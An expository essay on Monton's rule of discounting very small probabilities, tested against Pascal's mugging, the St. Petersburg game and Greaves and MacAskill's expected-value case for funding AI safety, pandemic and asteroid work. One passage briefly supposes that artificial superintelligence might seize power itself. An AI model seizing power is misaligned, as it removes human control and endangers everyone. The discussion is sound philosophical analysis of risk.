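# Bradley Monton's probability discounting and longtermist arguments for reducing existential risk

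## Monton's rule for very small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero before comparing options. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the practice in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and called it Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who first suggested it. It differs from discounting in economics, which values a benefit less because it arrives later.

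Monton's rule bears on strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Arguments for that view often multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. If small probabilities count as zero, such an argument may fail, depending on what the rule requires and how small a probability must be for the rule to apply.

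### Expected utility and two awkward cases

Monton challenges the standard theory of choice under risk, on which a rational person maximizes expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker rates a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 6 and a soaking at 0, and the chance of rain is 30%. Taking the umbrella guarantees 6. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the walker should leave it. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5, so the walker should take it.

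In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) reviews two standard reasons for accepting this theory. First, the average result of a long series of gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value, so maximizing expected value looks like the best policy in the long run. Second, a mathematical theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of plausible axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

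The trouble starts when a tiny probability meets a huge prize. Nicolaus Bernoulli described the first such case, using a die, in a letter of September 1713, and Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin in 1728. In the modern version of this St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and a first heads on flip n pays 2^n dollars. The chance of that outcome is 1/2^n, so every possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

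(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no upper limit, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

Cramer, and later Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, replied that an extra coin matters less to a person who already has many. Cramer calculated that if the value of money grows only as its square root, his version of the game is worth about 2.9 units. But the problem returns with larger prizes, or with prizes that don't matter less as a person gets more of them. Kosonen, citing Monton, suggests days of life as an example of the second kind.

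The problem does not depend on infinity either. Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, observes that a game with a fixed maximum number of flips can already be worth an absurd sacrifice, and he takes this to support Monton. A reader commented on the post that Monton also uses a truncated game. Suppose a person with 10,000 days left to live, about 27 years, values every day equally and can stake them all on a game that stops after 10,001 flips and pays 2^n days if the first heads comes on flip n. The game's expected value is 10,001 days, so someone who maximizes expected value would play. The player has a three in four chance of getting four days or fewer, and about a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting more than the original 10,000.

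The second case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that grew out of online discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Nick Bostrom wrote it up as a dialogue in 2009, and *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) retells and extends it. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal declines, and the stranger keeps raising the offer, finally claiming magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. In Bostrom's dialogue the promise reaches a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. Suppose Pascal thinks the chance of delivery is one in 10 quadrillion, the most he will concede in Hiller and Hasan's continuation. The promise is then worth 100 happy days in expectation, which is a bargain for 10 livres. If Pascal still hesitates, the mugger can promise more.

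Hiller and Hasan think the mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game. One can dismiss the game because no casino could pay the larger prizes. That doubt does not help Pascal, since the tiny probability he gives the mugger already includes it. He might do better to insist that bigger promises deserve proportionally less belief, but when he tries this in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger keeps changing the terms until the expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal can always adjust his probabilities in response, but each adjustment looks chosen to get the answer he wanted.

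Monton also gives a moral version of the mugging. A stranger hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, saying this will spare a vast number of creatures in a distant galaxy from suffering. If your probability that this is true stays fixed while the stranger raises the number of creatures, the expected good of torturing the baby eventually exceeds the harm. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore risks doing something monstrous, which seems much worse than losing a wallet, as in the original mugging.

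### Fanaticism

Anyone who pays the mugger on these grounds reasons in line with fanaticism, the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. *Tiny probabilities of great value* states this view formally as the claim that, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, some utility U is large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain.

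If value has no upper bound, maximizing expected utility favors a gamble over a certain payoff u, however small the gamble's probability p, as long as the prize U is large enough. The gamble is worth p × U, which exceeds u whenever U is greater than u/p. The essay's example is a choice between saving one life for certain and a 10^-26 probability of saving 10^27 lives. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so the maximizer takes it and lets one person die, even though it will almost certainly save no one. If value has an upper bound, the argument can fail, because the prize needed to compensate for a very small p may exceed that bound.

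The same essay describes a case that makes it harder to dismiss fanaticism as absurd. A devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. That looks like a good trade. The next offer multiplies the years by ten again and lowers the probability by another 0.1%, and so on. After some 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10^21. To stop the series, one must at some point refuse a much larger prize because it is slightly less likely, or else deny that "better than" carries over from one trade to the next. The first position is called timidity, and Monton's rule is a form of it, because once a slight fall in probability takes a prize below the threshold, no increase in its size can make up for the fall.

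The same question arises outside the thought experiments with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A donation or a policy may change that risk only slightly, at a definite cost today, while the value at stake may include every future generation. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes the resemblance explicit in a dialogue where a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint out of a descendant of Pascal. The stranger appeals to research about humanity's long-term potential, whereas Bostrom's mugger appealed to magic.

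### The argument for setting small probabilities to zero

Monton argues that we should not maximize expected utility because, in cases like the St. Petersburg game and the mugging, people who do so will needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He proposes instead that we set very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them, before comparing the options.

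Monton's complaint depends heavily on the word "needlessly". The person with 10,000 days to live could have kept them by declining to play. The complaint concerns choices where ruin was nearly certain from the start and an ordinary, acceptable alternative was available. It would be weak if it also covered every sensible choice that ends badly through bad luck.

A committed maximizer can reply that a choice may be right even if it will probably end in disaster, because the small chance of success is worth so much. In an example from Kosonen, another Pascal gives this reply. Satan offers him a coin flip in which tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain and heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. Satan will repeat the offer about 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts. When the coin lands tails,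 he says he made the right choice given the information he had.

This example somewhat weakens the long-run defence of maximizing. That defence recommends whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, which here is to refuse every time. Kosonen concludes that the long-run argument cannot show that people should always maximize. The example does not affect the argument from the axioms, and someone who accepts all of them will reject Monton's first conclusion. However, the standard axioms also require utility to be bounded, so they do not support maximizing unbounded value.

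The negative half alone does not give the positive half enough support, since there are other ways to refuse the mugger. One is to accept the bound on utility. Hiller and Hasan prefer to argue that for every mugger who promises a reward for paying, there are many possible unseen benefactors who might reward Pascal for keeping his money, and that these possibilities cancel out. Discounting is attractive to people who care about large numbers of lives because Monton's rule changes only the probabilities and leaves the value of lives alone. A bound on utility, by contrast, makes each additional happy life matter less once there are very many of them, which Kosonen finds hard to accept as ethics. One drawback of Monton's rule is that it can rate a small chance of a prize no higher than no chance at all.

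The simplest form of the procedure, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, is to drop every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and maximize expected utility. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, calls Monton's idea "very intuitive" but thinks it needs a more careful formulation, because a game with enough different outcomes may have none that reaches the threshold.

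Nicholas J. J. Smith had defended a weaker position in 2014: for any lottery in any decision, there is some probability below which the agent need not consider outcomes. Smith argues that decision theory already tells us to ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and no one can reasonably demand infinite precision in following an instruction, so it must also be acceptable to ignore outcomes within some small distance of zero. Smith has to let the cut-off vary between lotteries, because with a single fixed cut-off a person could ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

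Smith therefore permits people to discount very small probabilities, whereas Monton thinks they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who agrees with Smith can still pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without being irrational by Smith's principle. Similarly, if Smith is right, people may decline to act on a minute chance of saving the future, but they cannot accuse longtermists who do act on it of making a mistake. That accusation requires Monton's stronger claim, which an argument about tolerable imprecision does not establish.

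### Where the threshold lies

Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", but he didn't say how small. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a figure in 1777. He noted that a healthy man of fifty-six pays no attention to the possibility of dying within the next twenty-four hours, although the odds against it, according to mortality tables, are only 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that people may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, and called such events "morally impossible". *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), a survey of this tradition, applies the term to a long run of tails in a single play of the Petersburg game.

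Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He thought nobody would worry about that difference. Both figures rest on what people in fact ignore. They show what people should ignore only if everyday reactions to risk are rational, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Buffon.

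Kosonen reports that Monton considers the discounting threshold subjective within reason, and that he suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^-16). In the St. Petersburg game, this corresponds to treating fifty tails in a row as something that will not happen. The probability that the first heads comes on flip 50 is about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, just above the threshold, while for flip 51 it is about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion, just below it. Only the first 50 outcomes therefore count, and each adds one dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth about $50. Scaling up the remaining probabilities changes this by far less than a cent.

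The same calculation works for the older thresholds:

| Threshold | Last flip that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13 | about $13 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17 | about $17 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | about $50 |

Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, yet the price of the game rises less than fourfold, because each halving of the threshold adds only one flip and one dollar. For this puzzle, then, leaving the exact threshold to personal judgment does little harm.

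In other cases, the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Under Monton's threshold, Pascal keeps his wallet if he thinks the mugger has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. If he puts the chance at one in a quadrillion, he must multiply it by the promised payoff and hand the wallet over. A project's one-in-a-million chance of preventing a global catastrophe counts as zero under Buffon's threshold but counts in full under Monton's, since it is two billion times larger than the smallest probability he would take into account.

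## Greaves and MacAskill on fanaticism and the comparison with Pascal's mugging

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the view precisely in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which starts about a century from now, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or a single donor should spend money when free to choose any cause, and how a person should choose a career. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a parallel claim about what people ought to do, but small probabilities already raise a problem for the claim about value.

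### From future lives to small probabilities

To test the claim, Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that money can do soon with the most it can do in the far future. Their benchmark for the near future is insecticide-treated bednets, which save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they estimate the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10^24, their low estimate is 10^18, and their restricted estimate is 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years with ten billion lives per century, and never creates conscious digital minds.

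Even on the restricted estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. A reduction this small will almost certainly change nothing, and it counts as a million lives only because Greaves and MacAskill evaluate options by their expected value. Later in the paper they relax several other assumptions, including that value is the sum of everyone's welfare, and they think the argument survives. But they say their treatment of very small probabilities "may be essential".

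Their most favorable example is work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. They worry that such a system might seize power itself, or that an authoritarian government might use one to make its rule permanent. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The reduction in risk is therefore:

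0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The first of these inputs is better supported than the second. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%, fifty times their own more cautious figure of 0.1%. The 1% is their own judgment, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

They make similar estimates for detecting the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. The table gives the expected number of lives that each $100 saves, or the equivalent in value.

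| Use of $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, all three long-term projects beat bednets. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety does.

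### The objection from fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They say that, intuitively, it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

Spending on AI safety has the same structure. At $4,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower-bound estimate, spending the same amount on AI safety has a 99.999% chance of making no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

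With the threshold Monton suggests, 5 × 10^-16, his rule still favors the gamble over saving the thousand people. The gamble's one-in-a-trillion chance is 2,000 times larger than that threshold, so it counts in full. To favor saving the thousand, a discounter needs a threshold above one in a trillion. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is high enough, but it would also reduce the AI estimate to zero. Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 is also high enough, and it would keep the AI estimate, which is only slightly above it.

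Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection as one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. In their conclusion, they list it among the weakest points in the case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the difficulty of knowing the long-run effects of our actions.

Greaves and MacAskill first reply that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences. They describe research on non-fanatical decision theories as "embryonic" and rely on a 2020 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, whose sequence of gambles, like the devil's trades, leaves timidity as the only alternative. Monton had published a non-fanatical theory two years before Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper, but he is not in its reference list. The paper is relevant to his rule because the rule is one way to avoid fanaticism, and because Beckstead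 and Thomas, who do cite him, argue against ignoring small probabilities.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and defends a more moderate view. Greaves and MacAskill's paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The chapter keeps the fanaticism objection, the figures for everyday risks and the 1-in-100,000 estimate for AI.

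Their second reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough for fanaticism to be a concern. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The AI estimate is ten times larger. Strictly, the comparison should use only the risk that the belt removes. If a belt prevents a third of fatal accidents, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose in a footnote, drivers who wear one are acting on a chance of about one in three million, which helps their case slightly.

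However, AI safety is the only one of their three examples in which the reduction in extinction risk exceeds one in a million. They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at about 1 in 22,000 and suppose that $250 billion would lower it by a hundredth, a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. They consider these figures very conservative. For asteroids, they multiply a 1-in-150-million chance of a large impact by a 1% chance that the impact would cause extinction and a 5% chance that preparation would prevent this, which gives about 1 in 300 billion for up to $1.2 billion. Strong longtermism needs only one good way to improve the far future, so a single example is enough for their reply. But asteroid detection, which they call the most scientifically robust case, has by far the smallest probability of the three, and the reply depends on the AI safety example, for which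 they had to supply a figure themselves.

Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals. Their example is a donor who gives $10,000 to a $10 billion effort that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. They put the donor's contribution at one in ten billion, but it should be one in 100 billion, because the gift is a millionth of the total. One in ten billion would be correct for the $1 billion effort they describe earlier. The error doesn't affect their point, since both figures are far smaller than the risks people ordinarily act on. The closest everyday case they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason.

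Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on, but not for a society. This is awkward because a society's $1 billion could consist of 100,000 gifts of $10,000, and it is hard to see how the total could be worth giving if none of the gifts is. They lean towards trusting the verdict about society. They cite psychological research suggesting that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not undermine their argument.

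### Are seat belts a fair comparison?

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay responding to the 2025 chapter, objects first that wearing a seat belt is barely a sacrifice, and is more like picking up a free lottery ticket from the ground than like giving up something large. The essay tries to quantify this difference by supposing that $100 million buys either 100,000 present lives for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^14 future lives. The sacrifice is then a billionth of the prize, so the seat belt is a good parallel only if fastening it is about a billionth as bad as dying. The author's intuition is that the parallel fails, though the author admits that intuitions about such small numbers deserve little trust.

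The parallel is closer than it looks when measured in time. Forty years is about 1.3 billion seconds, so a billionth of the life a driver might lose is a little over a second, roughly the time it takes to fasten a seat belt. The cases still differ morally, because the driver gives up a second of their own time to protect their own life, while a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets leaves other people to die of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill concede that other examples they use, such as voting or fighting in a just war, also don't require anyone to pass up a chance to save many identified people.

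The essay's other objection is that a 500-mile drive can also be treated as 500 one-mile drives. A driver who ignores one-in-a-billion chances and considers each mile separately will never buckle up, even if they think a seat belt is worthwhile for the whole trip. The essay proposes that drivers should instead judge the general policy of wearing a seat belt, given a lifetime chance of dying in a car crash of about 1 in 100. Monton also thinks people should evaluate repeated decisions together. If this is right, people who wear seat belts are responding to a risk of 1 in 100, so their behavior does not show that a one-in-a-million chance can justify a large sacrifice.

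Pooling decisions like this weakens the analogy but helps longtermists in another way, because a small gift then counts as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. One reader of the essay objected that a driver who skips the belt today will find it easier to skip it tomorrow, so one person's choices add up. A donor has much less influence over what everyone else gives. Someone could therefore wear a seat belt on every trip and still decline to act on the tiny effect of a single donation. The essay concludes that 1 in 100,000 is implausibly high for a discounting threshold, and that the core argument for strong longtermism survives.

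### Is existential-risk work a Pascal's mugging?

In Dylan Balfour's example, a stranger in a pub needs Pascal's descendant to admit only that buying him a pint could, through some extremely unlikely chain of events, help to save humanity. If the pint costs $5, the same money spent on bednets would save 0.00125 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the pint is therefore the better purchase as long as its chance of saving humanity exceeds about one in 10^27.

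Monton's rule lets us ignore the stranger, since one in 10^27 is far below even his threshold, but it doesn't discount the 1-in-100,000 estimate for AI spending. The cancellation argument from Hiller and Hasan also works against the stranger, since refusing the pint might save humanity by some equally strange route. That argument is harder to apply to asteroid detection, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and finding one early gives people a chance to deflect it or store food.

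The tiny probability also enters at a different point. Pascal doubts that his mugger can deliver anything at all. With extinction risk, the tiny probability is the difference-making one, the chance that one particular act or gift decides whether the catastrophe happens. The near-term risk of extinction is much larger, with estimates ranging from about 1% to 50% in two sources that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

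Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that probability alone cannot distinguish muggings from ordinary long shots. He compares two offers, each made in return for pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have equal expected value, yet he would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what he believes about how the world works, whereas magic fits only models of the world to which he gives almost no credence. He calls outcomes that depend on such models outlandish, and proposes that a rational person may ignore them, however large the reward.

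By this test, an asteroid strike is a long shot like the snow. An AI catastrophe seems to qualify as an ordinary risk, at least for anyone who gives real weight to the researchers' median of 5%. The status of the payoff is less clear, because the main estimate of 10^24 lives depends on humanity settling space or creating digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no known scientific obstacle rules out either, and ask whether discovering that civilization had spread across many solar systems would surprise us as much as winning the lottery.

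Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, is more skeptical about how much success would be worth. He grants that longtermist projects, taken together, may well have a better chance of success than Monton's threshold. But he thinks the largest estimates of their value all require that existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Longtermists call this combination of claims the time of perils hypothesis.

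The hypothesis matters because preventing one catastrophe gains little if another soon follows. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries after surviving this one. At ten billion lives per century, that is 90 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $100 would then save about 0.09 lives, less than four times as many as the same sum spent on bednets.

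Longtermists usually answer that the hypothesis need not be likely, since even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. Most such stories deserve a minute probability, so he wants evidence before he grants any of them 1%. He adds that the answer gets weaker each time longtermists use it, because a small credence in the time of perils, multiplied by small credences in vast populations and in the right moral theory, can fall below 5 × 10^-16.

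One way to arrive at Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18 expected lives is to give a one-in-a-billion credence to a future in which humanity fills the Solar System and 10^27 people live. If that credence is independent of whether the spending works, the chance that $1 billion for AI safety prevents a catastrophe and that future follows is about 10^-14, twenty times Monton's threshold. The chance is about 4.5 × 10^-16 for pandemic spending, just below the threshold, and about 3 × 10^-21 for asteroid detection. Someone who applied Monton's rule to these combined probabilities would ignore the Solar System future in the pandemic and asteroid calculations, and would then favor bednets over both projects. Someone who maximizes expected value would favor both projects over bednets, but only because of the one-in-a-billion credence.

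With a 1% credence in the Solar System future, all three projects stay above the threshold. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, replying to Thorstad, thinks credences around that size are reasonable. He reads Thorstad as ruling out interstellar settlement within the next two thousand years, which he considers overconfident. He also thinks neither side may treat its own starting probabilities as the default that the other must argue against.

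## Problems with ignoring small probabilities

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the chance that pandemic spending prevents extinction is far above Monton's threshold, but the chance that it does so and humanity then fills the Solar System may be just below it. Monton's rule doesn't specify which of these probabilities to compare with the threshold, so anyone who wants to use the rule against longtermism has to decide. Monton admits that he doesn't yet have "a perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory". Kosonen has examined several precise versions of the rule and found serious problems with each.

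### What counts as one outcome?

Naive Discounting ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, so whether a risk counts depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply about a 1 in 15 billion chance that an asteroid causes extinction in the next century, which is above Monton's threshold. But a century has about 877,000 hours, so the chance of extinction by asteroid in one particular hour of 2055 is only about 1 in 13 quadrillion. That is below the threshold, as is the chance for every other hour, so someone who lists the hours separately can ignore asteroids altogether.

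Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. This stops people from splitting outcomes by irrelevant details, but it does not help with the asteroid, because most people would rather humanity died out an hour later. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show the same difficulty for good outcomes with an even chance of ten happy years. This easily passes the threshold as a single outcome, but if it is divided into a vast number of slightly different ways the ten years could go, each may fall below the threshold, and Naive Discounting then treats the offer as worthless.

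Pruss describes a game in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large number. Suppose the top prize is $100 and the threshold is 1 in 100. Each of the 102 equally likely results then has a probability just below the threshold and is ignored, although the average prize is $49.50. Kosonen considers lowering the threshold in such cases until some outcomes count. This fails for an idealized dart that could land on any point of a board, where each point is worth a different amount and has a probability of exactly zero. One can reply that such cases hardly ever arise in practice. But if discounters may move the threshold whenever it leads to a bad result, longtermists can ask them to move it for existential risk as well.

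Another option is to ignore unlikely states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw, instead of unlikely outcomes. Kosonen shows that this can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the probability threshold for ignoring a state is 0.02.

| Option | Draw is 1 | Draw is 2 | Draw is 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
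| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

A beats B because A's 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. B beats C because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is too small to count. But C also beats A. To compare A and C, we have to treat a draw of 1 and a draw of 2 as separate states, since A and C differ in only one of them. Each state has a probability of 1%, so we ignore both. C is then better because it pays $1 and A pays nothing.

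### A tiny chance and no chance

Suppose pressing a button has no downside and a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving a stranger's life. Under Naive Discounting with Monton's threshold, pressing it is no better than leaving it alone. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points to related problems. People who ignore a possibility are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse.

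Kosonen reports two replies from Monton. The first is to add dominance to the rule, so that people should press the button after all. The second is that the violation should not count against discounting, because expected utility theory violates dominance too. Expected utility theory does violate dominance, but only by ignoring possibilities with a probability of exactly zero, such as the dart hitting one exact point, whereas discounting also ignores possibilities with a positive probability.

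Beckstead and Thomas answer that adding a dominance principle won't help when one option almost dominates another. If pressing the button costs a cent, dominance no longer applies, and the discounter keeps the cent even if the button has a tiny chance of saving a billion people. A committed discounter can accept this, since Pascal refuses to give the mugger his wallet for the same reason.

Kosonen shows that the rule can still choose a dominated option if it uses small probabilities only to break ties. Suppose the threshold is 0.03. Option A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. Option B is the same except that in one state with a 1% probability, it pays $100 where A pays $10. B is better. But neither option's chance of $100 reaches the threshold, so the rule drops both and scales up the remaining probabilities. A is then worth 0.5/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and B is worth 0.49/0.98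 × $10, or $5. Since there is no tie to break, the rule picks A, which has the higher value. Removing dominated options before discounting avoids the problem, though Kosonen finds this ad hoc.

### Tail Discounting and the money pump

Beckstead and Thomas put forward Tail Discounting as a cleaned-up version of the rule, and it deals with both problems. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a slice at each end whose probability equals the threshold, and maximizes expected utility over the rest. It uses the slices only to break ties.

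Dividing an outcome into many similar ones now makes little difference, because they stay next to each other in the ranking. The outcomes in which an asteroid strikes at different hours all lie near the bad end, and their combined probability is far larger than the probability that the rule ignores. Pruss's game is worth $49.50 again. In Kosonen's dominance example, A and B tie at about $5.11, and the tiebreaker favors B.

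However, Tail Discounting can recommend risking an enormous loss for almost nothing. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 0.01 and there are two options:

- **Risky:** a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million.
- **Safe:** a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing.

Tail Discounting removes the worst 1% and the best 1% of each option's outcomes. This removes the possible loss from the risky option, leaving a certain $1. The safe option keeps half of its chance of paying nothing, so it is worth 0.97/0.98, or about 99 cents. The risky option therefore ranks higher under Tail Discounting, however large the possible loss. Without discounting, the risky option has an expected value of about −$9,999.

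The example also makes the discounter vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to someone but together leave them worse off for certain. Suppose the risky option works as follows. There is a 98% chance of getting $1 straight away. Otherwise, the player faces a coin flip that pays $1 on heads and costs $1 million on tails. The pump has three steps:

1. The player holds the risky option and knows that, if the coin flip comes up, an exploiter will let them swap it for nothing.
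2. They would accept the swap, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above the threshold. Keeping the risky option therefore really means ending up with the safe one, which they value about a cent less.
3. The exploiter offers to cancel the future swap for half a cent, and the player pays.

The player now has the risky option minus half a cent. They could have had it for free by refusing both offers, so they are half a cent worse off whatever happens.

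The player could avoid paying by deciding at the start never to swap and sticking to that plan. But if they reach the coin flip, they must accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1, when they could walk away at no cost. Kosonen thinks no plan could make this reasonable, and one can change the example so that the loss is almost certain at that stage. Kosonen also says Monton can't avoid the problem by claiming that people should evaluate repeated decisions together.

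With Monton's threshold, the player would pay at most about one part in 2 quadrillion of the $1 prize to cancel the swap, so exploiting the player would earn almost nothing. The preference itself is the more serious problem. Kosonen acknowledges that a discounter may see this part of the objection as begging the question, since the rule tells people to ignore a sufficiently unlikely disaster, however bad.

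### What timidity costs

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timid views in general. They devised a case called the devil's trades, in which each trade looks excellent but accepting all of them leads to almost certain death. They use a general version of the case to prove that every theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, is fanatical (which they call reckless), is timid, or allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

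One of their arguments against timidity involves a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win activates a machine that saves 1,000 people. An upgraded machine saves 10,000 but fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each upgrade multiplies the number of people saved by ten if the machine works, and saves at most one fewer if it fails. After 1,000 upgrades, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and the machine saves nobody if it fails. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must reject at least one upgrade. Tail Discounting with a threshold of 9.95% rejects the first, because it ignores the 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and counts only the one life lost if the machine fails. The same argument works with much smaller thresholds.

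Timid views can also make a decision depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose the chance that a distant galaxy contains a large population is just below the threshold. We can't affect that chance, but we can choose between two ways of creating people here. The first creates a vast number of people if the distant population exists. The second has a tiny chance of creating a smaller number if it doesn't. The first may create a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. But only the second raises the overall chance that a large population exists to above the threshold, so the discounter prefers it.

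A discounter can avoid this by looking only at the difference each option makes. But Kosonen notes that the discounter must then sometimes choose one option over another that has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Discounters must still accept some long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, any certain good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could exclude all the objectionable gambles and no others, though they suggest a vague threshold might help. Monton leaves the threshold to personal judgment. Kosonen thinks this suits a person's own preferences more than ethical questions about which option is better. If the threshold is subjective, longtermists can choose a low one without making a mistake.

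Fanaticism has serious problems too. Someone with unbounded utility values the St. Petersburg game more than any prize it could yield. If they hold a ticket for one game, they will want to exchange whatever they win for a ticket to a second, identical game, even though neither ticket was better at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory faces a version of this problem or violates dominance. Kosonen adds that agents with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to money pumps.

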